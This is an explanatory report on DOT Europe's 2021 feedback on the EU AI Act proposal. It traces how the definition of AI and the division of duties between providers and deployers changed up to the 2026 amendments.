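# DOT Europe's 2021 feedback on the European Commission's AI Act proposal

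## Who DOT Europe is, what the Commission proposed and what DOT Europe filed

DOT Europe is a Brussels trade association that represents large internet companies to European Union (EU) institutions. In September 2021 it published a position paper on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed on 21 April. The association supported the Commission's plan to regulate AI according to risk. It also wanted the law to cover less software, to treat fewer uses as high-risk and to specify more clearly what each company in a supply chain must do. After years of negotiations, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Euronews, 2024).

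### The association and its members

DOT Europe dates from 2000 and, according to its website, relaunched under its present name in 2020. It was previously called EDiMA, the European Digital Media Association. Its stated mission is to support policies for an "innovative, open and safe internet". It describes itself as consensus-based, meaning that its members agree on a position before the association takes it to policymakers. A text that so many firms can accept is probably more general than what any one of them would have written alone.

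DOT Europe had 21 members in September 2021, according to a list at the foot of a press release (DOT Europe, 2021). Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were the largest. Facebook, TikTok, Twitter, Snap and Nextdoor ran social networks, while eBay, Etsy, Allegro and OLX ran marketplaces. Airbnb and Expedia sold travel, Spotify streamed music and King made mobile games. The others were Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the review site Yelp, the web portal Yahoo and Hopin, a host of online events. The membership has since changed, with Alibaba, for example, joining in June 2024.

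DOT Europe's staff is small for the size of its membership. LobbyFacts' *DOT Europe* page, which republishes the association's entries in the EU's register of lobbyists, lists four full-time lobbyists and spending of €700,000 to €799,999 in 2023. The larger members also run their own lobbying operations.

These companies had two different things at stake. Some sell AI to other businesses. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the examples of Google AutoML and Amazon SageMaker, which let customers train a model by uploading data and adjusting settings. Sellers of such tools care a great deal whether the legal duties fall on them or on the customer. Nearly all the members also use AI in their own services to rank posts, recommend songs, target advertising or find content that breaks the rules. They worry about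 whether a regulator will put their ranking or moderation software in the strict category. According to Schyns, Google told the Commission in private meetings that it was an "AI first company" with AI behind all its products. For such a company, the legal definition of AI determines how much of the business the law covers.

### The April 2021 proposal

The Commission sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with stricter obligations at higher levels. The proposal banned a few practices at the top level outright, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personal data. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the second level, only if the systems met a set of requirements. Systems at the third level had to be transparent, so that people would know, for example, that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Everything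 else, from spam filters to video games, counted as minimal risk and was covered only by voluntary codes of conduct.

Most of the law's requirements apply to the second level, high-risk uses. These included AI in critical infrastructure, education, hiring, law enforcement, migration and the courts, areas the proposal listed in Annex III. Schyns cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of all AI systems would fall into this group. The annex did not list music recommendation or marketplace search. For much of DOT Europe's membership, how loosely the Commission had worded the list and what legislators might add to it therefore mattered more than what it contained in April 2021.

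The Commission based its rules for high-risk AI systems on EU product-safety law. A company that makes lifts or toys has to show that its product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale, and the proposal required the same of the "provider" of a high-risk AI system. The provider is the firm that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. It would have to ensure the quality of the training data, write the technical documentation, make human oversight possible, test the system and take it through a "conformity assessment", the formal check against the requirements. The organisation that uses the system in its work, such as an employer or a bank, had far fewer duties. The proposal called this organisation the "user", a term the final Act replaced with "deployer".

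DOT Europe did not object to this model as such. In an October 2023 letter, it even appealed to the EU's product framework to oppose later plans that it thought departed from that framework (DOT Europe, 2023). But the model works best for a product with one maker and one purpose, and much of what Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell is software that customers use for their own purposes.

### The feedback call and the September paper

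Before drafting the Act, the Commission consulted the public between February and June 2020 on a White Paper with several regulatory options, and received 1,216 contributions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed the 505 that came from identifiable organisations located in the EU. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for the law to contain mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and three other matters. Businesses and their associations averaged 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and non-governmental organisations 4.72. Businesses therefore wanted a law, but a laxer one than the other groups did, and DOT Europe took a similar position a year later. The scores are limited evidence of views on the 2021 text, because respondents were rating broad principles. A company could call data quality very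 important in 2020 and still find the Commission's article on data unworkable.

The second call, on the finished proposal, opened in April 2021. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the Commission promised to summarise all the feedback for the European Parliament and the Council to inform their debate. Neither had to act on it. The call closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 submissions, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues at the law firm Latham & Watkins. That was a quarter of the 2020 number, though Tech Monitor described it as far more than other technology bills had attracted. The respondents were a mixed group and included a research centre in Cambridge, from which Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) sent *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. They noted that the EU's website also carried it.

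It is unclear what, if anything, DOT Europe filed on the Commission's portal. DOT Europe (2021) dates its position paper 8 September on its website, but in a press release of 14 September it referred to a paper "published today". Both dates fall after the call had closed. The paper may be a reworked version of something the association filed in the summer, or a separate document; the available sources don't show which. Web searches found neither the full text of the paper nor any filing by DOT Europe on the portal. This account of its 2021 position therefore relies on the press release and the website's two-sentence summary of the paper, which show what the association asked for but very little of how it argued.

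Both short texts address the "co-legislators", the Parliament and the Council. The Commission only proposes EU laws. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own version. Negotiators from all three institutions then settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it. This process had hardly begun in September 2021, which helps to explain why a paper could still be useful then. Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper with Bulgaria's comments on the first 29 articles, gives 26 October as the deadline for such comments, six weeks after DOT Europe's press release. The Council's first compromise text followed in November, and the Parliament appointed its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, in December.

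In its press release, DOT Europe asked for a definition of AI that excludes purely statistical and linear programming systems, and a high-risk category that covers only dangerous and harmful applications. It also asked the legislators to change training data requirements that it considered impractical, clarify the balance of responsibilities along the supply chain, and streamline enforcement. The summary on the website adds that the law should set out how the definition of high-risk AI can change later. Siada El Ramly, the association's director general, said the Act could become a cornerstone of AI regulation and strengthen investment, provided that "complex enforcement mechanisms and vaguely defined categories" did not undermine its aims. Neither text mentions the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on which the association based one of its main arguments two years later.

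### How DOT Europe pressed its case afterwards

DOT Europe's next public step with a known date came more than a year later, on 8 November 2022, when it started an online campaign called #AIstrikingthebalance. In videos for EU policymakers, it showed beneficial uses of AI and asked for a balance between safeguards and innovation. The campaign was well timed, because the Council did not adopt its negotiating position, called a general approach, until 6 December, and the Parliament was still working through thousands of amendments that its members had tabled by June.

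DOT Europe also lobbied less publicly, in meetings with members of the European Parliament (MEPs). MEPs publish some of their meetings with lobbyists, and in data collected on 16 January 2023 Schyns found 1,012 about AI, with 551 different lobbyists. DOT Europe had nine, as many as the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch and the companies Bosch and Huawei. Google had the most with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18 and Microsoft with 14. Meta, formerly Facebook, had ten. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all members of DOT Europe in 2021, and together they had 52 meetings in their own names, almost six times as many as the association. These figures suggest that DOT Europe was one of the more active lobbyists in the Parliament, but that its biggest members mostly lobbied in their own names.

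Schyns acknowledges large gaps in the count. MEPs who lead on a file for the Parliament or for their political group have to report meetings, but for most others reporting is voluntary. Some MEPs who had to report published their meetings only after the Observatory contacted them, and no member of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group reported a meeting on AI. The count also leaves out meetings with MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting. The search included any meeting whose title or subject referred to AI, including those connected with a special committee on the topic, so an unknown share of the 1,012 meetings had nothing to do with the AI Act. The nine meetings counted for DOT Europe are best read as a rough minimum for its meetings with MEPs on AI in general.

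There is even less evidence for the other two institutions. Council diplomats do not have to declare their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission publishes only lobbyists' meetings with commissioners, their close staff and directors-general. LobbyFacts lists 36 such meetings for DOT Europe between November 2014 and April 2024, none with AI as its stated subject. Disinformation, copyright and the Digital Services Act come up repeatedly. The list would not include any talks with the officials who drafted the AI Act.

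Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, drew a much stronger conclusion than meeting counts can support. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), the web summary of its report, the group writes that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". The results it cites are that the Parliament and the Council had narrowed the definition of AI and put off the question of general-purpose systems, which can serve many different tasks. Both outcomes suited the technology industry, but governments and MEPs had their own reasons for preferring a narrower law. Industry and trade associations, which had 56 per cent of the recorded meetings, were also not all asking for the same things. The report's better evidence is the documents that the Observatory obtained through freedom-of-information requests, but the ones it quotes at length concern Google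 and Microsoft rather than DOT Europe.

On 23 February 2023 fourteen trade bodies, including BusinessEurope and the carmakers' association ACEA, called on MEPs to keep to the risk-based approach. Insurance Europe's *Industry groups call on MEPs to ensure AI Act is risk-based* (2023) does not list DOT Europe among the signatories. The fourteen wanted a narrower definition of AI, an Annex III with only "truly high-risk" uses and a proper allocation of responsibilities along the value chain. DOT Europe had asked for all three in 2021, so its absence is weak evidence of disagreement.

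The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and the trilogues began the same day, according to the law firm Bird & Bird (2023). DOT Europe was busiest towards the end of this process, when it issued or signed four texts in under eleven weeks. In a discussion paper on generative AI dated 13 September, DOT Europe (2023) urged the negotiators not to let speed harm the quality of the law. On 29 September it signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) with fourteen other associations, several of which had also signed the February paper. El Ramly's letter to the negotiators followed on 23 October. DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with five other associations dated 27 November, dealt with general-purpose models and copyright in training data.

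Only two of the six points in the October letter continue requests from 2021. One is the limits of the high-risk category, where DOT Europe now objected to treating every system that profiles people as high-risk. The other is the division of responsibilities, which it now tied to who is legally liable for harm. The remaining four points concern general-purpose models, bans on sorting people by biometric data, labels on AI-generated content, and copyright. The letter does not mention the definition of AI, which was the first request in the 2021 press release.

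## Which software should count as AI

DOT Europe's first request in 2021 concerned the test that decides whether the AI Act applies to a piece of software at all. The Commission's test had two parts. Under Article 3(1), which the Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces, an AI system was software that could generate outputs such as content, predictions or recommendations "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I of the proposal. That annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, contained three groups:

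- Machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, belongs here.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that experts have written down. Early programs for medical diagnosis worked this way.
- Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods, which look for the best solution among many.

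Nearly all software produces output for a purpose a person chose. The list of techniques therefore had to separate AI from other software, and "statistical approaches" and "optimization methods" were too broad for that. The Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) pointed out that even a program using basic linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, met the definition. An ordinary spreadsheet can run such a regression. The drafters had wanted a definition that was "as technology neutral and futureproof as possible", and the proposal let the Commission amend the list later.

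### What DOT Europe wanted to exclude

DOT Europe asked the legislators to leave "purely statistical or linear programming systems" out of the definition of AI. Its press release does not define either term or give an example.

The first is a delivery planner that uses linear programming, where "programming" is an old word for planning. Someone writes down a quantity to minimise, such as cost, and the limits the plan must stay within, and a solver finds the best plan within those limits. It is linear because the costs and limits must all be simple sums, with no squares or products of the unknown quantities. Suppose a company has 100 parcels in depot A and 80 in depot B, and two towns expect 90 each. A parcel from A costs €2 to send to the first town and €4 to the second, while a parcel from B costs €3 to either. The cheapest plan sends 90 parcels from A to the first town, and A's other 10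 and all of B's to the second, for €460. People supplied the goal, the prices and the limits, and the program learned nothing from past deliveries.

The second is a credit score that uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. A bank supplies records of past borrowers, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best match who failed to repay. In a toy version with one factor, the score might be

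z = −3 + 0.8 × (number of missed payments)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with no missed payments then has an estimated 5 per cent risk of default, and one with two missed payments has a 20 per cent risk. The formula shows how much a missed payment counts, but the 0.8 came from the data and was not chosen by a person. Most of the later argument about the definition depends on this difference between the two programs.

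DOT Europe's request would have removed little of its members' best-known software from the definition of AI. Modern systems for ranking posts or recommending songs rely on machine learning, which the association did not ask to exclude.

### The arguments on each side

The best argument for the exclusion is that software such as a parcel planner poses no risk that people need protection from. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another Brussels association of technology companies, had argued this at more length in August. It objected that the definition covered many applications "even when they pose no major concerns around data, opaqueness, safety and reliability". Companies would have to check whether the law applied to software not conventionally called AI. DIGITALEUROPE suggested covering only techniques that could be high-risk because they evolve or because of another feature of how they work. In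 October, ZPP's *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), signed by industry, made a similar complaint about "statistical methods", which it described as tools that most software companies use.

A broad definition would have burdened companies less than these papers imply, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk uses. A parcel planner is not on the Annex III list, so calling it AI would have changed little for the company running it. The Commission slightly overstated the point when it later wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems would face no requirements under the Act. Article 4 of the final Act obliged everyone who provides or uses an AI system to ensure that their staff understood AI, whatever the risk, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The 2026 regulation softened this into a duty to take supporting measures. The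 legal check and some staff training add modest costs.

Two civil society groups, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, made the opposite case on 23 November 2021, when governments in the Council were already discussing a narrower definition. In Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), they argued that what matters is a system's impact on people, "not the specific type of technology causing the impact". Public authorities were using fairly simple software to manage welfare payments and training for the unemployed, and companies were using it to score people's creditworthiness. The groups also pointed out that the Act was already selective, since it set requirements mostly for the uses listed in Annex III. If the definition also excluded simple tools, a system with a listed use could still escape those requirements, and developers would have a reason to choose simpler methods.

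This objection is serious because an applicant who is wrongly refused credit is just as badly off whether the bank used logistic regression or a neural network. Under DOT Europe's wording, the bank could perhaps have avoided the high-risk rules by choosing the regression. The two groups gave no example of a company choosing its method to avoid such rules, but the AI Act was still only a proposal in 2021.

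DIGITALEUROPE's suggestion resolves only part of this. Opaque or self-changing systems do carry extra risks, but a transparent formula can also treat people unfairly. The German Association of Actuaries gave a fuller reply in June 2026, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification*. Actuaries calculate risks and prices for insurers, often with regression. The association accepts that the law affects which methods companies choose, but its conclusion is the opposite of Access Now's. It argues that companies have less reason to prefer a readable formula if it brings the same duties as a neural network. It adds that financial supervisors already oversee insurers' models, so the AI Act would regulate them twice.

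The argument about incentives is partly convincing, although documenting and testing a formula with five weights should cost much less than doing the same for a neural network. The argument about existing supervision holds for insurers and banks, but not for welfare offices where payments depend on a similar formula, because financial supervisors do not oversee those offices.

### How the wording changed

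The definition went through three more versions after the proposal, and the Commission then issued guidelines on interpreting the last one. The table applies each text to the two programs. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings.

| Text | Delivery planner (linear programming) | Credit score (logistic regression) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | In | In |
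| DOT Europe's request, September 2021 | Out | Probably out |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Unclear | In |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Unclear | In |
| Final Act, 2024 | Unclear, probably out | In |
| Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Unclear, probably out | Unclear |

The Council of the European Union appeared to give DOT Europe what it wanted. Its general approach, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), limited the definition of AI to systems that infer how to achieve their objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also deleted Annex I, including the separate group for statistics and optimisation. Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, wrote that the purpose was to distinguish AI more clearly from simpler software.

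But the Council had moved most of the deleted group into new recitals, which explained the two remaining approaches. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that help readers interpret its articles. Recital 6a named logistic regression and Bayesian estimation as examples of machine learning, so the credit score still fell under the definition. The recitals gave "search and optimisation methods" as examples of both approaches. Lawyers at WSGR Data Advisor called the new definition only "slightly narrower" than the old one.

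The Council added one real exclusion, for systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It is unclear whether this covers the delivery planner. People wrote its goal and limits, and the solver follows a fixed procedure. But nobody specified that ten parcels should go from depot A to the second town. The program calculated that, which looks a lot like inferring how to achieve an objective.

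The Parliament took a different approach in the text it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the lawyers' network GALA (2023), it aligned its definition with that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares the texts side by side and shows that the Parliament also removed the sentence about a list of techniques. Its recital 6a described machine learning as optimising the parameters of a model from data, which is how a bank fits a logistic regression. The Parliament added that simpler techniques, such as Bayesian estimation and decision trees, "may also lead to legal gaps" that the law should address, a position close to Access Now's. It was no clearer than before whether the planner would count as AI. The Parliament wanted to distinguish AI from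 "simpler software systems" by its capacity for learning, reasoning or modelling, and an optimiser arguably does some reasoning and modelling.

By October 2023, neither the Council nor the Parliament wanted to keep the Commission's list, which is probably why DOT Europe left the definition out of its letter that month.

The final Act combines the two approaches. Its Article 3(1) covers a "machine-based system" that works "with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the physical or digital world. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit. The definition names no techniques. The accompanying explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, keeps the Council's exclusion for rules written solely by people. It also still lists machine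 learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but no longer mentions logistic regression or optimisation.

Under recital 12, the capability to infer includes the ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". The credit score meets this test because its weights come from data. The planner probably falls outside the definition because it derives no model from data. But the recital also covers systems that infer from a "symbolic representation of the task to be solved", which could describe the planner's equations.

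### The Commission's guidelines of 2025

The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved a first version of its guidelines four days later. IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports that an earlier consultation on the definition and on banned practices received nearly 400 replies. Industry sent 47.2 per cent of them, and respondents warned against accidentally regulating conventional software.

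The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dates from 29 July. It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In it, the Commission describes four kinds of system that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation or helps to allocate a satellite's bandwidth.
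- Basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database or showing sales in a chart.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. The example is a chess program that evaluates positions without having learned from data.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

These examples support the case that the delivery planner is outside the Act, since it would be odd to cover a plain optimiser but not one with machine learning added. However, the Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, and does not explain how to reconcile the two passages.

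It is harder to tell whether the credit score counts as AI. In paragraph 42 of its guidelines, the Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". But regression is a statistical model that people fit using optimisation, not really an optimisation method itself. The sentence could mean that all regression is outside the Act, or only software that speeds up such calculations. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (Data Protection Report, 2025) calls the guidelines "explicit" about this exclusion.

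The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) read the paragraph more narrowly. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), published the day after the first version, ICCL argued that regression is excluded only when it serves to improve optimisation. A logistic regression that helps decide who receives public assistance would still be AI. ICCL also found a contradiction with the Act. Under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of these should be enough. The Commission accepted that the models in paragraph 42 can infer, but still classed them as basic data processing. It wrote that many years of use could be a sign that a method belongs in that category. ICCL called that reasoning "bizarre", since a method's age has no bearing on what it does.

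ICCL's claim of a contradiction is well supported, because logistic regression learns its weights from data. The July version nevertheless kept the passages that ICCL had criticised. Where guidelines conflict with the law they interpret, the law prevails, so a bank that relies on paragraph 42 to keep its credit score outside the Act is taking a legal risk.

### The dispute in 2026

Financial companies want more certainty about which software counts as AI. The German actuaries welcomed paragraph 42 but complained that it left a "grey area". On 8 June 2026 they asked the Commission to confirm that linear and logistic regression, and related models, are generally not AI. They argue that these models fall outside the definition because they lack autonomy, do not adapt in use and do not infer in the required sense.

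The first two arguments are weak under the Commission's own guidelines. These count a system as autonomous enough if it can produce an output that no person controls or exactly specifies, and they treat adaptiveness as optional because the Act says only that a system "may" have it. The argument about inference is only slightly stronger. The actuaries stress that a fitted formula always gives the same output for the same input, but so do many trained neural networks. The Commission also applies "infers" mainly to the development stage, and the weights in the actuaries' own motor insurance example are statistical estimates.

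Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL, wanted the exclusion written into the Act itself. It complained that the Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, a November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, had left the definition unchanged. The EU adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. The definition changes explained in its preamble concern small and mid-sized companies and the term "safety component". The Commission could still clarify the matter without a new law by updating its guidelines, which it promised to do based on practical experience in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*.

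Other institutions have instead asked for an exemption from the high-risk category. The European Central Bank (2026) issued an opinion on the Omnibus on 13 March. According to the consultancy iason, it proposed that linear and logistic regression in credit scoring should generally not count as high-risk, because the methods are transparent and banks have long used them. This would help banks almost as much as a narrower definition of AI.

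The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, opposed such an exemption in its comments on the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems. It argued that regression can still seriously affect people's rights when it helps to decide on credit, insurance prices or welfare, as CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports. Access Now made the same argument in 2021. The issue will matter in practice when the high-risk duties for credit scoring begin to apply, on 2 December 2027 at the latest according to Leaseurope's *New application dates*.

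## How duties should be divided between providers and users

The AI Act proposal imposes duties for high-risk AI systems. In September 2021 DOT Europe asked the legislators to clarify "the balance of responsibilities along the supply chain", but it did not specify in its press release which duties should move or which companies should take them over.

### Who owed what under the proposal

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to check its data, document the system, identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and write instructions that stated its accuracy and known limits. After the sale, the provider had to keep collecting customers' experience with the system, fix or withdraw it if it was faulty, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The user had to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs, monitor its performance,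 and make sure that any data the user entered suited the system's purpose. If something went seriously wrong, the user had to stop using the system and tell the provider.

A user took on all the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it put the system on the market or into service under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counted as a provider.

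Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on its "intended purpose", which the European Commission defined as the use that the provider had in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider could therefore largely decide for itself how its product was classified.

Suppose a cloud company sells an image-recognition service that learns to sort photos from labelled examples its customers upload. A shipyard trains the service on old weld photos that its inspectors have graded. It then uses the service to score photos of test welds sent in by applicants for welding jobs, and invites those with the best scores to an interview. The cloud company has never mentioned hiring in its advertising, but hiring is on the Annex III list, so the shipyard now has a high-risk system.

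Under the proposal, the shipyard would probably have become the provider, because it put a high-risk system into service under its own name. The rule on changing a system's purpose would not have applied, because it covered only systems that were already high-risk, and a general image service was not. The cloud company would have had no duties under the high-risk rules, and the articles on providers and users did not require it to help the shipyard. The shipyard would have had to write technical documentation for software it had not built and could not inspect.

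### The supplier's difficulty

A cloud company may have thousands of customers and know little about what each of them does with its service. On this basis, DIGITALEUROPE argued in August 2021 that a provider "cannot reasonably foresee all potential uses" of a system, or the data customers will later use to retrain it, so only the user can carry out some of the duties. It wanted companies to be free to divide responsibilities by contract.

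The *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Proposal for an AI Act*, dated 4 October 2021, makes a similar argument. Its ten signatories include the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Polish employers' union ZPP. DOT Europe did not sign it, so the letter is evidence of what other industry groups wanted rather than of DOT Europe's own position.

DOT Europe was worried about general-purpose APIs, the interfaces through which customers' programs use a supplier's software. It gave the example of a police force starting to use an open tool for detecting deepfakes. In its view, the supplier often has neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the duties for high-risk systems. It also objected that providers would have to monitor their systems after sale without seeing how customers had built them into their own products.

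The deepfake example is weaker than it looks, because a supplier that had not aimed its tool at the police could have cited its instructions and sales material to argue that it had never provided a high-risk system. A supplier that advertised its service as suitable for anything was at greater risk of being treated as the provider of such a system, because the definition of intended purpose did not specify how to treat such claims.

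The complaint about monitoring is stronger when a company sells a finished hiring tool to hundreds of employers. The proposal required users to report serious incidents and malfunctions to the provider, but an employer may never notice that a tool ranks good applicants too low, since it does not meet the people it rejects. Contracts would not solve this on their own. An employer such as a shipyard is unlikely to negotiate terms with a large cloud company, and the welders it rejects are not party to the contract.

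### The case against moving duties downstream

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, argued in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that large suppliers should carry more of the burden. Many small developers build their products on models that a handful of non-European companies offer through APIs. If the duties fell on the firms that adapt such a model, potentially hundreds of them would each have to check it, whereas its maker could check it once before selling it. The small firms also couldn't meet some of the duties, because they have no access to the original training data, can't fully document the model and can't vouch for how its maker managed risks.

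Schyns also wrote that shielding the companies that build the models "tears a massive hole in the regulation" and offers little accountability to anyone who suffers discrimination. In July 2022 Google had told the Commission that the rules on data governance and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote that nobody could comply with the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose.

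Each side was right about what one of the companies cannot know. The cloud company cannot know how well its service grades welds, since that depends on the photos and on what the shipyard counts as a good weld, and the shipyard cannot know what the service had learned before the first photo was uploaded. A law that puts every duty on one company would therefore require it to certify something it cannot check. It makes more sense for each to answer for what it controls, and for the supplier to tell the customer what it needs to know.

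### How the legislators divided the work

According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". But France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed duties for such systems against the wishes of some governments. The general approach of December 2022 was a compromise. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Council of EU* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI that becomes part of a high-risk system, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and written an implementing act, a secondary law with the details. Schyns described this as kicking the can down the road for at least a year and a half.

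In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", its term for models that are trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The makers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks before release, vet their data sources, involve independent experts in testing and give downstream firms documentation. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

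The final Act has separate rules for systems and for models. Article 25, reproduced with the 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, closes the gap in the shipyard case. A customer now becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The cloud company stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the shipyard. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, enough documentation to assess compliance, warnings about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing.

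The cloud company owes the shipyard none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its service into a high-risk system. This is a large exception, because one sentence in the terms of service might be enough. A shipyard that ignored that sentence would have all the provider's duties and no right to the cloud company's help, much as it would under the Commission's proposal.

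Article 25 separately requires a written agreement on information and assistance between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model or component for it. This rule has no exception for suppliers that have banned high-risk uses, and it is unclear how it works alongside such a ban. A supplier that has banned these uses is unlikely to want to sign a contract to support one.

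The legislators also added to the duties of the user, now called the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the shipyard must assign someone with the right training and authority to oversee the tool. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses AI to help select them. An employer that uses a high-risk system on its existing staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand. These duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools.

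| Duty in the shipyard example | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, as amended in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meet the high-risk requirements | Shipyard, probably | Shipyard |
| Give the shipyard documents, warnings and test access | No such duty | Cloud company, unless it ruled out high-risk uses |
| Agree in writing on information and assistance | No such duty | Shipyard and cloud company |
| Oversee the tool in use and keep logs | Shipyard | Shipyard |
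| Tell applicants about the tool | No such duty for users | Shipyard |

Real supply chains are often longer than this. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a customer may have a contract with a cloud company but none with the maker of the underlying model. An AI agent may also call a search engine while it runs, and the search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. Even a free search service would need the written agreement, because only open-source tools are exempt. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers, such as those in medicine, if they cannot tell how much they will have to disclose. Apple and Microsoft, which could be among those suppliers, were among the companies that gave support or input to the project behind the paper.

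### Rules for the models themselves

Makers of general-purpose models have their own duties, whatever their customers do. Under Article 53, they must document how they trained and tested a model, and give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. Their makers must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply while other bodies develop technical standards. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*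 (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) analyses the code.

DOT Europe had opposed such a structure in its October 2023 letter, urging the negotiators not to put foundation models and general-purpose systems into a "multi-tier framework". The Commission had just suggested criteria similar to those for very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DOT Europe replied that such proxies "do not capture output risks".

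The objection to using user numbers is partly fair, since a model with few users can be dangerous and a popular one fairly harmless. But the number of users determines how many people a flaw affects. Nobody can measure the risks of a model's outputs before testing it, so regulators also need a simpler way to choose which models to test first. The final Act relies mainly on training computation, which is also a proxy, but lets the Commission consider the number of users when it adds models to the upper tier.

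When the negotiators announced their deal in December 2023, DOT Europe (2023) said it was "disappointed by the significant departure from the original risk-based nature" of the law. It did not name any article, but El Ramly reused a line from the October letter about a failure to understand "where one technology ends and the other begins". In October that line had been about the tiers, so DOT Europe was probably objecting to the model rules again.

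DOT Europe was right that the approach had changed. The Commission had proposed to regulate uses, whereas Article 53 applies to a general-purpose model even if every use of it is harmless. The argument for the change is that a flaw in a model can spread to every product built on it, and only the maker can examine how the model was trained. Article 53 also responds fairly directly to the association's 2021 request for clearer responsibilities, though probably not in the way its largest members wanted.

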